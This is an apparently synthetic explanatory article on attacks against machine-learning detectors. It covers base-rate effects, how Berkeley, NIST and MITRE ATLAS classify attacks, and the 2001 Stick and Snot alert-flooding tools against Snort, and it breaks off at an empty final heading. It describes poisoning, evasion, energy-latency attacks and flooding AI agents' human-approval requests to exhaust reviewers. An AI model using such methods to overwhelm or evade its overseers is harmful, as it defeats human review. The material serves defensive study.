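# Integrity, Availability and Confidentiality Attacks on Machine-Learning Detectors

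## Detectors, their two kinds of error, and what attackers want from them

A machine-learning detector is a program that classifies inputs as harmful or harmless using a rule learned from examples. Mail providers use detectors to catch spam, network operators to find intrusions in traffic, antivirus companies to check files, and chatbot companies to screen users' prompts. Because the rule is learned from data, a detector can adapt as spammers and intruders change their methods, but outsiders can also influence the rule because some of the data comes from them. An attacker may want to get harmful input past the detector, make it useless to the people who rely on it, or learn what its owner wants to keep secret. In computer security, these are attacks on integrity, availability and confidentiality, respectively.

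### From examples to a decision

Developers build a detector from a training set of past inputs, usually each labeled harmful or harmless. Software reduces every input to features, the measurable properties the detector uses to decide. In a spam filter, a feature may record whether a given word occurs in the message. In a detector for network traffic, it may be the volume on one link during one time slot. A learning algorithm then searches for the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training set, or the least serious ones, often with a penalty on complicated rules so that the chosen rule also works on new inputs.

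The trained detector gives each new input a score. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes the fairly simple method used by SpamBayes, a spam filter whose source code is public. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It then combines the scores of the words in a message into one score for the message, treating each word as independent evidence.

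To turn a score into a decision, the operator needs a threshold above which the detector flags the input as harmful. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags both as spam, and at 0.95 it flags only the first. SpamBayes has two thresholds and labels messages that score between them "unsure".

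What happens after a detector flags something depends on the system. A mail filter usually moves the message to the spam folder automatically. In a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions, a flagged event becomes an alert in a queue. An analyst then performs alert triage, a first review that closes the alert or passes it on for investigation. Some systems combine the two approaches. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that sends its uncertain cases to security analysts. People or slower software doing these checks can examine only a limited number of alerts in a given time, and this review capacity matters as much to an attacker as the detector does.

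### Two ways to be wrong

A harmful input that the detector flags is a true positive, and a harmless one that it lets through is a true negative. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless input that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. These are the detector's two kinds of error. In a spam filter, a false positive is a legitimate message in the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam message in the inbox.

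Three ratios describe how often these things happen. What matters is the group that each one divides by:

- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ all harmless inputs
- False-negative rate = false negatives ÷ all harmful inputs
- Precision = true positives ÷ all flagged inputs

The detection rate, or recall, is one minus the false-negative rate, so a detector that misses 10% of harmful inputs has a detection rate of 90%.

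Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, and lowering it does the reverse. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along this curve. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the defender needs a better detector, perhaps one that uses other features or more data. A defender who raises the threshold to stop a flood of false alarms therefore lets more harmful inputs through, and an attacker can count on that.

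### Why most alerts can be false

Precision depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are harmful. Suppose that a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful events and flags 0.1% of the rest. Its results for one day are as follows:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
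| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8%. Eleven alerts in every twelve are false.

The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*,

precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is close to 1, and false alarms make up most of the denominator. Raising the detection rate to 100% would lift precision in the example only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value, with detection still at 90%, would lift it to 47%. The misses are almost invisible, because the ten missed harmful events are among nearly a million events that raised no alert, and nobody has a particular reason to look for them there.

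Ignoring the base rate when judging such figures is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more plausible detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, the share drops to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 2% even with perfect detection.

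Axelsson then compared this requirement with test results published at the time. Several detectors produced false alarms at ten to a thousand times the required rate, although the best came close to it. The requirement rests on assumptions, because the number of intrusions a day was a reasoned guess and no one had run experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Axelsson relied instead on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

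*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still lists this arithmetic among the main causes of alert fatigue, the wearing down of analysts by a constant stream of alerts. It cites a measurement at one working operations centre from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues), where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. That is far lower than the 8% above. The figure comes from a single site, though, and the other alerts need not all have been false alarms in the strict sense, since Yang and colleagues distinguish attack attempts from benign triggers.

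### Three objectives

An integrity attack is an attempt to get harmful inputs past the detector. For example, a spammer might replace the usual sales words with less common synonyms so that the message scores below the threshold. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that a disguised advertisement may sell less, which limits how much the spammer will change it.

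An availability attack is meant to make a detector or the service behind it unusable, or to overwhelm the detector's reviewers, often through false positives. Huang and colleagues describe a spammer who causes a filter to block so much legitimate mail that the user turns it off, which lets the spam through without the spammer having to evade the filter. False-positive flooding is an attack that causes so many false alarms that real alerts are lost, ignored or switched off.

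A confidentiality attack is meant to extract the detector's rules, parameters, training data or users' data. Suppose a company trains its spam filter on its own mail, and an outsider can send test messages and see which are blocked. The outsider takes a message that the filter normally blocks and adds possible project names to it, one at a time. If one name reliably gets the message through, that name probably occurs in the company's legitimate mail. Many papers, including one by Huang and colleagues, call this a privacy violation.

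These are working definitions. Published classifications disagree at the edges, for instance over whether an availability attack has to involve false positives at all.

### The same objective by different means

What an attacker wants does not settle how the attacker will go about it. Barreno and colleagues treat the objective as one of three independent axes. Another is whether the attacker interferes with training. Poisoning is an attack that works by changing the data a detector learns from. A deployment-time attack leaves the trained detector unchanged and works through the inputs sent to it. (Older papers say "causative" for poisoning and "exploratory" for deployment-time attacks.)

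The spammer who uses synonyms attacks at deployment time, but could also try poisoning the filter's training data. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some time before the campaign, the spammer sends out innocent messages that say "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that records only which words occur, so if the filter trains on the innocent version as legitimate mail, the advertisement will later pass. The plan fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts, and it works less well for messages that need a word such as "Viagra", which is already a strong sign of spam.

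Availability attacks can also target either training or deployment. A poisoner can send spam padded with everyday words, so that a filter trained on it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks ordinary messages. At deployment time, an attacker can run a spam campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender. The victim's inbox then fills with bounce notices, holiday replies and angry demands to stop. None of these is spam, so a filter that lets them all through has made no error, but the victim can no longer find the mail that matters. An attacker could also delay everyone's messages by sending many emails with pictures to a filter that analyses images slowly. The definition includes "often" because false positives are the most common way to make a detector unusable, but not the only way.

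Confidentiality attacks mostly happen at deployment time, through queries to the detector. Huang and colleagues add that an attacker who can influence some of the training examples might use that influence to make the system reveal something about the others. A few attacks need access during both training and deployment. In what NIST calls backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the inputs they want the model to misclassify.

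The remaining axis is how specific the attack is. A targeted attack aims at one or a few chosen inputs, and an indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class of them. A poisoner might want the filter to block one particular order on its way to a competitor, or as much normal mail as possible. Barreno and colleagues regard this axis as a spectrum more than as two distinct categories. The difference matters to the defender because losing a single message barely changes any overall error rate.

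### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Developers often judge a detector by its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are correct. In the worked example above, accuracy is 99.9%. A program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.99%, because only 100 of the million events are harmful. Google gives a similar warning in its course, with an example where 1% of cases are positive and a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

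Accuracy cannot be used to distinguish a working detector from an absent one, or to notice an integrity attack. If attackers successfully disguised every harmful event in the example, the 90 true positives would become false negatives, but accuracy would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In real data, accuracy can also stay high while a detector misses more harmful cases, even without an attacker. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained a detector of malicious Android apps on two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store. The 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese app markets in the first dataset and from Google's store in the second. Accuracy fell from 99.4% on the first dataset to 98.0% on the second, while the share of malicious apps the detector caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%.

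Accuracy is an equally poor measure of the damage from an availability attack. In the worked example, an attacker who caused 5,000 extra false alarms a day would lower accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but reviewers would face more than five times as many alerts, and precision would fall to 1.5%. A confidentiality attack can leave accuracy unchanged, because copying a filter's rules doesn't alter its decisions.

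Reporting the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and precision instead of accuracy helps only partly, because all of them come from a test set of past inputs. Most learning methods assume that future inputs will resemble the training data, but an attacker may deliberately send inputs that do not. Biggio (2024), in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, a commentary on the work of Arp and colleagues, stresses that previously collected data cannot properly represent such attacks, so testers have to simulate them against the particular system. Of the 30 papers from leading security conferences that Arp and colleagues reviewed, more than half at least partly failed to consider attacks on the learning system itself, and more than half used performance measures unsuited to the task.

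A security test therefore needs a separate measurement for each objective. For integrity, it is the share of deliberately disguised harmful inputs that get past the detector. For availability, it is the number of false alarms, or the delay, that an attacker can cause with given resources, relative to review capacity. For confidentiality, it is how much an outsider can learn from a given number of queries.

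## How published classifications define the three objectives

Testing each objective separately requires some agreement on which attacks belong to it. The classifications by a research group at Berkeley, by NIST and by the US research organisation MITRE differ on several common attacks. All of them draw on general computer security, where integrity means that nobody has improperly altered information and availability means that people can use a system when they need it. These definitions are hard to apply to a detector because it is itself a system and also guards another. A legitimate email in the spam folder looks like a loss of integrity, because the filter's output is wrong, but also like a loss of availability, because the recipient cannot find the message.

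### The Berkeley group's three axes

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the three axes as influence (training or deployment), security violation and specificity, using an intrusion detector as the running example. In its terms, an integrity attack produces false negatives. Availability attacks are "a broader class" that cause so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable.

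With two values on each axis, the scheme has eight classes. A targeted availability attack through training makes the system unusable for one person or service, while an indiscriminate one makes the whole learner unusable. The deployment-time classes are less developed, because in 2006 the group thought of such attacks mainly as ways to discover information. The scheme describes a deployment-time availability attack as finding a set of points that the learner misclassifies. An attack that causes a flood of false alarms fits this description poorly, because it need not discover anything.

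The security violation axis had no category for privacy. Barreno and colleagues mentioned attacks that make a learner reveal its internal state, but they treated probing mostly as a step towards finding an intrusion that the detector permits. Their 2010 paper tied availability more closely to denial of service, usually through false positives. Huang and colleagues added privacy in 2011 and discussed it separately because they considered it different in kind from integrity and availability violations.

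Huang and colleagues define availability attacks in two ways on the same page. The first definition repeats the 2006 wording, in which false positives and false negatives make a system unusable. The second describes a denial of service in which the filter wrongly blocks harmless inputs. A single blocked email satisfies only the second definition. Their example of a targeted availability attack also follows the second definition, with a business owner stopping a competitor from receiving customers' orders by email. The 2006 phrase "unusable for one person or service" could reconcile the two definitions if the filter blocked most of the competitor's mail, but it hardly describes the loss of one order.

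Huang and colleagues also describe the contest as a game:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, *H*.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for tampering with the training data and another for tampering with later inputs.
3. The algorithm learns a rule, *f*, from the contaminated training data.
4. The evaluation compares the rule's decision *f*(*x*) on each later input *x* with the correct label *y*.

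The influence axis determines which procedures the attacker can use, and the other two axes determine which mistakes the attacker wants. The evaluation in this game only compares *f*(*x*) with *y*, so an input that takes a minute to process but is classified correctly does not count against the defender, and neither does leaked training data.

### Availability as access to a service

NIST published its classification, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025. For predictive AI, which includes detectors, NIST defines an availability attack as deliberate interference with other users' or processes' "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. The definition does not mention errors. The attack can occur during training or deployment, but the harm usually appears at deployment. The availability attacks NIST lists are poisoning of the training data or the model's parameters, and energy-latency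 attacks.

An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make a model do far more computation than usual. A language model, for example, takes longer to process text that breaks into many small units or prompts a long answer. NIST notes that the attacker needs only query access to the model, and that researchers have developed such attacks for many tasks in computer vision and language processing. Suppose a file scanner spends 10 milliseconds on an ordinary file and two seconds on a specially made one. An attacker could keep the scanner fully occupied by sending one such file every two seconds, rather than 200 ordinary files. Depending on the operator's settings, the system might then release files that have waited too long, letting harmful ones through unscanned, or hold them and delay everyone.

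NIST defines an integrity attack as one that forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions that the attacker wants. This category includes evasion, in which the attacker changes an input at deployment time to alter the model's prediction. The definition is not limited to false negatives, so an attacker who alters a harmless file to make a detector flag it violates integrity under NIST's definition and availability under the Berkeley group's.

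Poisoning appears under both integrity and availability. Targeted poisoning, which affects a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning come under integrity. NIST lists clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples, under both. Energy-latency attacks are the only availability attacks on NIST's predictive-AI list that work through queries alone, so the list has no separate entry for flooding a deployed detector with false alarms.

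For generative AI, NIST adds misuse violations, in which an attacker gets around a developer's restrictions on harmful use. A harmful prompt that evades a chatbot's detector can therefore be both an integrity failure of the detector and a misuse violation of the chatbot.

### Privacy or confidentiality

Huang and colleagues define a privacy violation as obtaining information from the learner that compromises "the secrecy or privacy of the system's users". Read strictly, this definition excludes an attack in which an outsider copies a filter's word scores but learns nothing about any user. NIST's definition includes that attack because it covers leakage of any restricted or proprietary information, such as a model's parameters, architecture or training data.

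NIST acknowledges that "confidentiality" is more common in traditional cybersecurity, but it prefers "privacy" because researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to use that word both for stealing information about a model and for exposing its training data. NIST also points out that a finished model may reveal some of its training data to anyone who queries it, even if developers used cryptography to keep that data confidential during training.

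For detectors, "confidentiality" is a clearer general term than "privacy", because the secret is often a threshold or rule rather than personal information. But it groups a company's loss of a trade secret with harm to the people whose emails trained a spam filter. NIST separates the two within its privacy category. It classifies model extraction, which seeks information about the model, as a model privacy attack. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, is a data privacy attack.

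### MITRE ATLAS and analysts' time

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at one stage of an operation. The July 2026 release, MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), has 16 tactics, none of which corresponds exactly to integrity, availability or confidentiality. The Impact tactic covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy AI systems and data, so it includes attacks on both integrity and availability. The Exfiltration tactic covers stealing models or data.

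Technique names can also mislead readers who know the other schemes. In Erode AI Model Integrity, which the Berkeley group would call an availability attack, the attacker degrades a model's performance until its users lose confidence in it and perhaps go back to doing the work by hand.

The entry closest to false-positive flooding is Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046), which MITRE created in May 2021. The attacker sends data that increases the number of detections, so analysts waste time reviewing and correcting the results. A newer paragraph in the entry covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. In this version, the attacker causes large numbers of low-severity events that need auditing or agent actions that need a person's approval.

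MITRE added that paragraph between November 2025 and 27 May 2026. The entry was last modified on the later date, but so were most techniques in the release, so that date probably marks a general revision, and the exact day of the addition is uncertain. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a wider expansion of the catalogue's coverage of agents, which concluded with the April 2026 updates.

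The addition extends the technique beyond false positives to correct outputs that a person still has to review. The attacker exploits that need for review when an agent correctly asks permission before deleting a file, or when an audit log accurately records a trivial event as low-severity.

As of November 2025, MITRE classified the chaff technique under Impact. In the July 2026 release, its maturity is Feasible, the lowest of three levels. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines Feasible as having worked in a research or academic setting. The next level, Demonstrated, requires a successful exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and Realized requires that an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. Because both higher levels refer to AI-enabled systems, flooding a detector that uses hand-written rules would not raise the rating.

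MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects both involve, such as files and messages. Its entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* repeats the ATLAS description but lists no digital objects or related defences.

### Four attacks under each scheme

The following table applies the published definitions to four attacks. None of the three bodies has classified all four, so some placements are a matter of judgement.

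| Attack | Berkeley group | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a filter so that it blocks one order to a competitor | Targeted availability | Integrity, as targeted poisoning | No close match for the objective; External Harms for the damage |
| Flooding analysts with false alerts at deployment time | Indiscriminate availability | Integrity by method; availability if it disrupts the service | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data |
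| Sending an input that slows computation | No clear place in the 2006 or 2011 definitions; availability in 2010 | Availability, as an energy-latency attack | Denial of AI Service |
| Copying a model and using the copy to evade the original | Exploratory integrity in 2006; privacy, then integrity, in 2011 | Privacy, then integrity | Several techniques, ending in Impact |

The blocked order shows the disagreement most clearly. The Berkeley group judges integrity by what happens to the system behind the detector, where a false negative lets something hostile in and a false positive keeps something legitimate out. NIST judges it by whether the model itself still produces the right predictions, and here a targeted poisoner has made it produce a wrong one. Both readings of "integrity" are reasonable.

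The difference can leave a gap in testing. Suppose a company hires one team to test availability and another to test integrity. The availability team follows NIST and checks for slow inputs and for poisoning that degrades the whole model. The integrity team follows the Berkeley group and looks for harmful messages that get through. Both teams have followed a published definition, but neither checks whether an attacker can block one customer's order.

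A tester who counts only wrong decisions may never time the detector, and so miss inputs that slow it down. MITRE D3FEND's *Denial of AI Service* describes both floods of requests and inputs crafted to require large amounts of useless computation. The two need different defences, since limiting the number of requests does little against an attacker who needs only a few requests that take a lot of computation.

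With the copied model, the main disagreement is over where one attack ends and the next begins. MITRE ATLAS includes a case in which researchers from Skyld extracted models from the Google Photos Android app. Some of the files were encrypted, so the researchers intercepted them after the app had decrypted them. The entry breaks the case into seven steps, from discovering which machine-learning software the app used, through collecting and extracting the models, to the possible consequences. It reports the extraction as something the researchers did, but lists only as a possibility that an attacker could use the copies to design images that evade the app's face and object detection. An owner who treated the extraction only as a privacy matter might find that no personal data had leaked and close the case, although the attacker could now prepare an evasion attack offline.

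### Defining availability by errors or by effects

The best argument for defining availability by error type is that a tester needs only a set of labelled inputs to apply the definition. Two laboratories with the same inputs and the same detector will get the same count. The definition also gives the person simulating an attack a clear aim: to raise the scores of harmless inputs or lower those of harmful ones. It also covers the blocked order, even though the service is running normally for almost everyone. Someone who prefers this definition could leave slow inputs to the engineers who already deal with overloaded servers.

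But the same number of false positives can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. In the earlier example, the network's detector raises about 1,090 alerts a day, 90 of them for real intrusions. Its analysts can review 1,500 alerts a day, so they examine them all. Suppose an attacker causes 5,000 extra false alarms a day, bringing the total to about 6,090. If the analysts cannot tell which alerts matter and pick them at random, they review about a quarter, including roughly 22 of the 90 real ones. The detector still catches 90% of intrusions, but only about 22% of intrusions now reach an analyst. A company whose analysts could review 10,000 alerts a day would still examine every alert.

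This is the strongest argument for defining availability by its effect on the service. The attacker has produced only false positives, yet 68 more intrusions a day go unexamined, much as they would after a successful integrity attack. A definition based on effects also covers inputs that are slow to process and the approval requests in the newer ATLAS text, where the detector or agent may have made no error. Its drawback is that the tester has to know how the detector is used and how many alerts its reviewers can handle. An attack's classification can also change when the company hires more analysts.

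False-positive flooding is better classified by its effect, because it works by exhausting review capacity. Operators still need the error count to work out how much of that capacity an attacker can use up. Whether a single false positive denies someone a service depends on what the system does with the prediction. If a filter deletes the competitor's order, the customer cannot reach the supplier, even though the filter's overall availability is almost unchanged. If the filter makes the same error but only adds a warning label, the supplier can still read the order.

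## Alert flooding against the Snort intrusion detector, 2001

By early 2001, several programmers had independently built tools that could overwhelm a network's security staff with false alarms. The tools exploited Snort, a free program that watches network traffic for intrusions. People wrote Snort's detection rules by hand instead of training it on examples, and anyone could download the rules. But the flood also affects the people who read the alerts, and they face the same problem when a learning algorithm produces the rules.

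### From detection rules to false alarms

A Snort rule lists properties of a packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of a rule for BackOrifice, a Trojan horse program. The rule raises an alert when a UDP packet arrives for port 31337 and contains a particular sequence of bytes. An attacker who wants a false alarm only has to send such a packet. Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues (2005), in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, use the term over-stimulation for sending traffic that matches the rule for an attack but is not a successful instance of it.

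Coretez Giovanni of Endeavor Systems, a US security company, automated the process in a tool called Stick. Giovanni, in *Fun with Packets*, observes that Snort's rules have a fixed syntax, like a programming language, so a program can translate them. Stick works in three steps:

1. It reads a file of Snort rules.
2. For each rule, it generates a function that builds a matching packet.
3. It runs these functions in random order and puts forged source addresses on the packets.

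Stick takes its patterns from the current rule file, so a defender can't remove the false alarms with a fixed filter. In *Stick DOS*, a mailing-list message from the same author, Cortez (2001) put the output at about 250 false alarms a second.

A second tool, Snot, also used Snort's rule files. According to its documentation, quoted in *Test scripts for NIDS* (Arndt, 2004), Snot randomises everything a rule leaves open, to make it harder to write a rule that detects Snot itself. The documentation suggests using the tool to "keep your friendly IDS [intrusion detection system] monitoring staff busy".

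### The FBI's warning

Giovanni planned to give vendors a few months to prepare before releasing Stick. The technique became widely known sooner, when the National Infrastructure Protection Center, the FBI's cybercrime division, issued a public warning. Krebs (2001) reported the warning in *Intrusion Detection Systems* on 15 March, and LinuxSecurity (2001) reproduced its text. It described a software package that could send a detector too many "false positives" to handle. An intruder might then exploit an unrelated weakness while the detector was out of action.

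The warning did not name Stick or the affected products. LinuxSecurity's news summary *stick causes an anti hacking panic* called the warning vaguely worded and reported that some people saw it as bureaucratic panic, since Stick's author was already working with security companies. The security software archive Packet Storm later carried a copy of Stick.

Academic researchers had been working on the same idea since autumn 2000. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, called it "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. Their tool, which they did not release, could imitate almost all the rules they tested. They thought attackers would very likely use the technique, but found it hard to say whether any already did. The evidence from 2001 therefore consists mainly of tools and laboratory tests, with no measured damage from a real intrusion.

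### What the flood does

A flood can first overwhelm the sensor, the machine that inspects the traffic. In Giovanni's tests, Snort on Linux used all the processor time and started dropping packets. RealSecure 5.5, a commercial detector from Internet Security Systems (ISS), stopped working two seconds after the attack began. Tedesco and Aickelin add that the alerts can fill the sensor's disk. If a real intrusion occurs while the sensor is dropping packets or cannot record alerts, the analyst may never receive an alert about it.

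Suppose instead that the sensor keeps up with the traffic. The network in the earlier example produces 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, and its analysts can now review 1,200, so they read every alert. An attacker then adds 10,000 false alerts, which brings the total to about 11,090. If the analysts choose 1,200 of these at random, they review about 11% of the alerts and, on average, see about 10 of the 90 true ones.

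With *T* true alerts, *F* ordinary false alerts, *A* added false alerts and capacity for *C* reviews, the expected number of true alerts read is

*T* × *C* ÷ (*T* + *F* + *A*),

as long as the total exceeds *C*. Doubling the staff raises the result only from about 10 to 19. To read everything, the company would need more than nine times its present capacity, while the attacker needed 40 seconds of traffic at Stick's reported rate. An intrusion that causes several alerts is harder to miss. If it causes five, the chance that an analyst reads at least one is about 44%, and with ten it is about 68%.

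The flood can therefore hide a real intrusion even though every true alert is in the log. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) call this an informational denial-of-service attack. In their example, an attacker repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins cause so many alerts that the operators do not respond in time to the temperature sensor.

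Staff can at least see from a large flood that something is wrong. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise Stick and were more worried about quieter attacks. In one, which they call target conditioning, an attacker repeatedly triggers one harmless alert until the administrator marks that activity as a false positive, then uses the same activity in a real intrusion. This needs far fewer packets than a flood, and overloaded analysts still make it easier by writing the blanket suppression rules that Ndichu and colleagues describe.

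### Thresholds, ranking and grouping

An obvious response is to show analysts only the more serious alerts. Early Snort rules either matched or did not, but version 1.8 added priorities, which an operator could use as a rough score. Suppose that a higher threshold removes 90% of the ordinary false alerts and a third of the true ones. Its effect on the flood depends on how the added alerts, or chaff, score:

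| Situation | Alerts to review | Share read | True alerts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 1,090 | 100% | 90 |
| Flood, original threshold | 11,090 | 11% | about 10 |
| Higher threshold, chaff scores like ordinary false alerts | 1,160 | 100% | 60 |
| Higher threshold, all chaff scores above it | 10,160 | 12% | about 7 |
| Original threshold, chaff grouped into 100 items | 1,190 | 100% | 90 |

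In the fourth row, the defender discards 30 true alerts and keeps all the chaff. An attacker with Snort's public rule file could cause this by sending packets that match only the highest-priority rules.

The attacker may also be able to lower the priority of the real intrusion. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, exploited the fact that Snort 1.8.6 stopped at the first matching rule. They added 13 characters to a working attack on a time server and fixed its source port, so that the packet also matched a rule for a minor nuisance. The attack still succeeded, but Snort reported only the minor event under some orderings of the rule files.

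Ranking avoids a fixed cut-off, since analysts start with the most suspicious alert and work down the list until they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues tested ranking on eight datasets in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). They scored each alert by its severity and by four patterns: how many alerts affected the same machine or user at about the same time, how many different rules had fired, how rare the alert type was, and whether its timing was irregular. The combined score had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92, against 0.72 for severity alone and 0.5 for no ranking. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

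But the benign alerts in these datasets came from ordinary activity, so the result does not show how the ranking would handle chaff. An attacker who sent the same packet thousands of times would produce a common alert type with little variety, and two of the patterns would lower its rank. Stick sets off many different rules in quick succession. If it targeted one machine, the volume and variety of alerts would both make that machine appear to be under serious attack, and a quiet intrusion elsewhere would rank lower. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) addresses part of this problem by computing a ranking policy against a simulated attacker who adapts to it.

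Ranking alerts works best when it uses information that is hard for the attacker to fake, such as whether the target machine runs the software that the attack exploits. But an operator who ignores attacks on machines without that software also misses signs that somebody is trying to break in.

Grouping helps when the chaff is repetitive. In the last row of the table, software combines the 10,000 added alerts into 100 items, and the analysts can again review everything. If the attacker varied the packets enough to leave 5,000 groups, the analysts would read only about 18 true alerts. The table's figures also depend on no true alert ending up inside a group of chaff that an analyst dismisses.

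### Connection tracking in Snort 1.8

Stick could easily trigger alerts partly because Snort examined each packet on its own. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two computers must exchange three short messages, called a handshake, before they send data. Snort would raise an alert for a TCP packet with suspicious contents even if no handshake had taken place, in which case a real server would have ignored the packet.

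Martin Roesch, Snort's author, wrote a module called stream4 that tracks connections. He said in the announcement that one aim was to defeat Stick and Snot; *Stream4 and other stuff* (Mayers, 2001) quotes the announcement in full. With the right setting, Snort raises TCP alerts only for connections that have completed a handshake or shown traffic in both directions. Roesch announced the finished version on 9 July 2001, less than four months after the FBI's warning (Roesch, 2001, *Snort 1.8 released*).

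Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer later measured the effect of connection tracking with a similar tool, Mucus. Without tracking, Mucus reliably set off 949 of the 1,243 rules in Snort 1.8.6. With tracking on, Snort ignored all the packets for the 739 of those rules that covered TCP. The other 210, for UDP and ICMP, still fired because those protocols have no handshake to check. Connection tracking was off by default in the version they tested. Roesch (2004), in *Snort signature packet generator*, still advised people who wanted to trigger Snort alerts to use UDP or ICMP.

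An attacker can still get TCP chaff past this defence by completing real handshakes, but must send at least three packets for each alert and find a computer on the protected network that will answer. Forged source addresses also become much harder to use, because the computer sends its answer to the forged address. Tracking connections also uses memory. Roesch's default limit was 8 megabytes, above which the module discarded inactive connections more aggressively.

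### Throttling the alerts

Tedesco and Aickelin tried to limit the damage from floods that get past such checks. They used a token bucket, a common method for controlling the flow of data:

1. The bucket receives tokens at a fixed rate, *r* per second, until it holds its maximum, *b*.
2. Each alert that arrives takes one token and passes to the analyst.
3. If the bucket is empty, the filter holds back the alert.

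One bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second can pass at most *b* + *rt* alerts in *t* seconds. With a maximum of 20 tokens and a rate of two per second, it passes at most 100 alerts from a 40-second flood of 10,000. If the bucket is full when a burst begins, it passes every alert in a burst of up to 20.

A single bucket for the whole sensor would discard real alerts along with the fake ones. Tedesco and Aickelin therefore combined the method with an attack graph, a map of how an intruder could move from one weakness to the next on a particular network. Each exploit in the graph gets its own bucket, so a flood of one kind of alert does not use up another's tokens. Alerts that match nothing in the graph go through a separate bucket for each rule. The software counts the alerts it holds back and can report how many times an alert occurred.

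They tested the design on recorded traffic from a hacking contest, where an attacker had sent about 7,343 ICMP packets a second. They ran the recording twice with about 1,600 rules, switching on the buckets only the second time. Alerts fell from 300,741 to 696, and the log shrank from about 475 megabytes to about 1 megabyte. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) describes a simpler version without the attack graph, which cut 300,299 alerts to 109.

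These results show that throttling can protect the sensor and its disk, but not that real alerts survive. In the companion paper *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) acknowledge that the recording contained no multi-step attack scenarios, so they had to add plausible consequences to the graph. The count of 696 does not show whether an analyst would have found an intruder.

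The recording was also an easy case because the flood was repetitive. If Stick spread its 10,000 packets evenly over 500 rules, each rule would fire about 20 times in 40 seconds, and buckets with the tested settings would let every alert through. The attack graph could still help by excluding alerts that fit no route through the network, but only if the graph is complete.

An attacker could also send chaff that matches the same rule as the planned intrusion. When the bucket is empty, the filter holds back the real alert too and counts it as a repeat. Tedesco and Aickelin reduce this risk in the simpler design by storing the differences between repeated alerts, such as their times and source addresses, so that an analyst can expand the group later. The analyst still has to look for the real alert among thousands of near-copies.

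### When the rules are secret or learned

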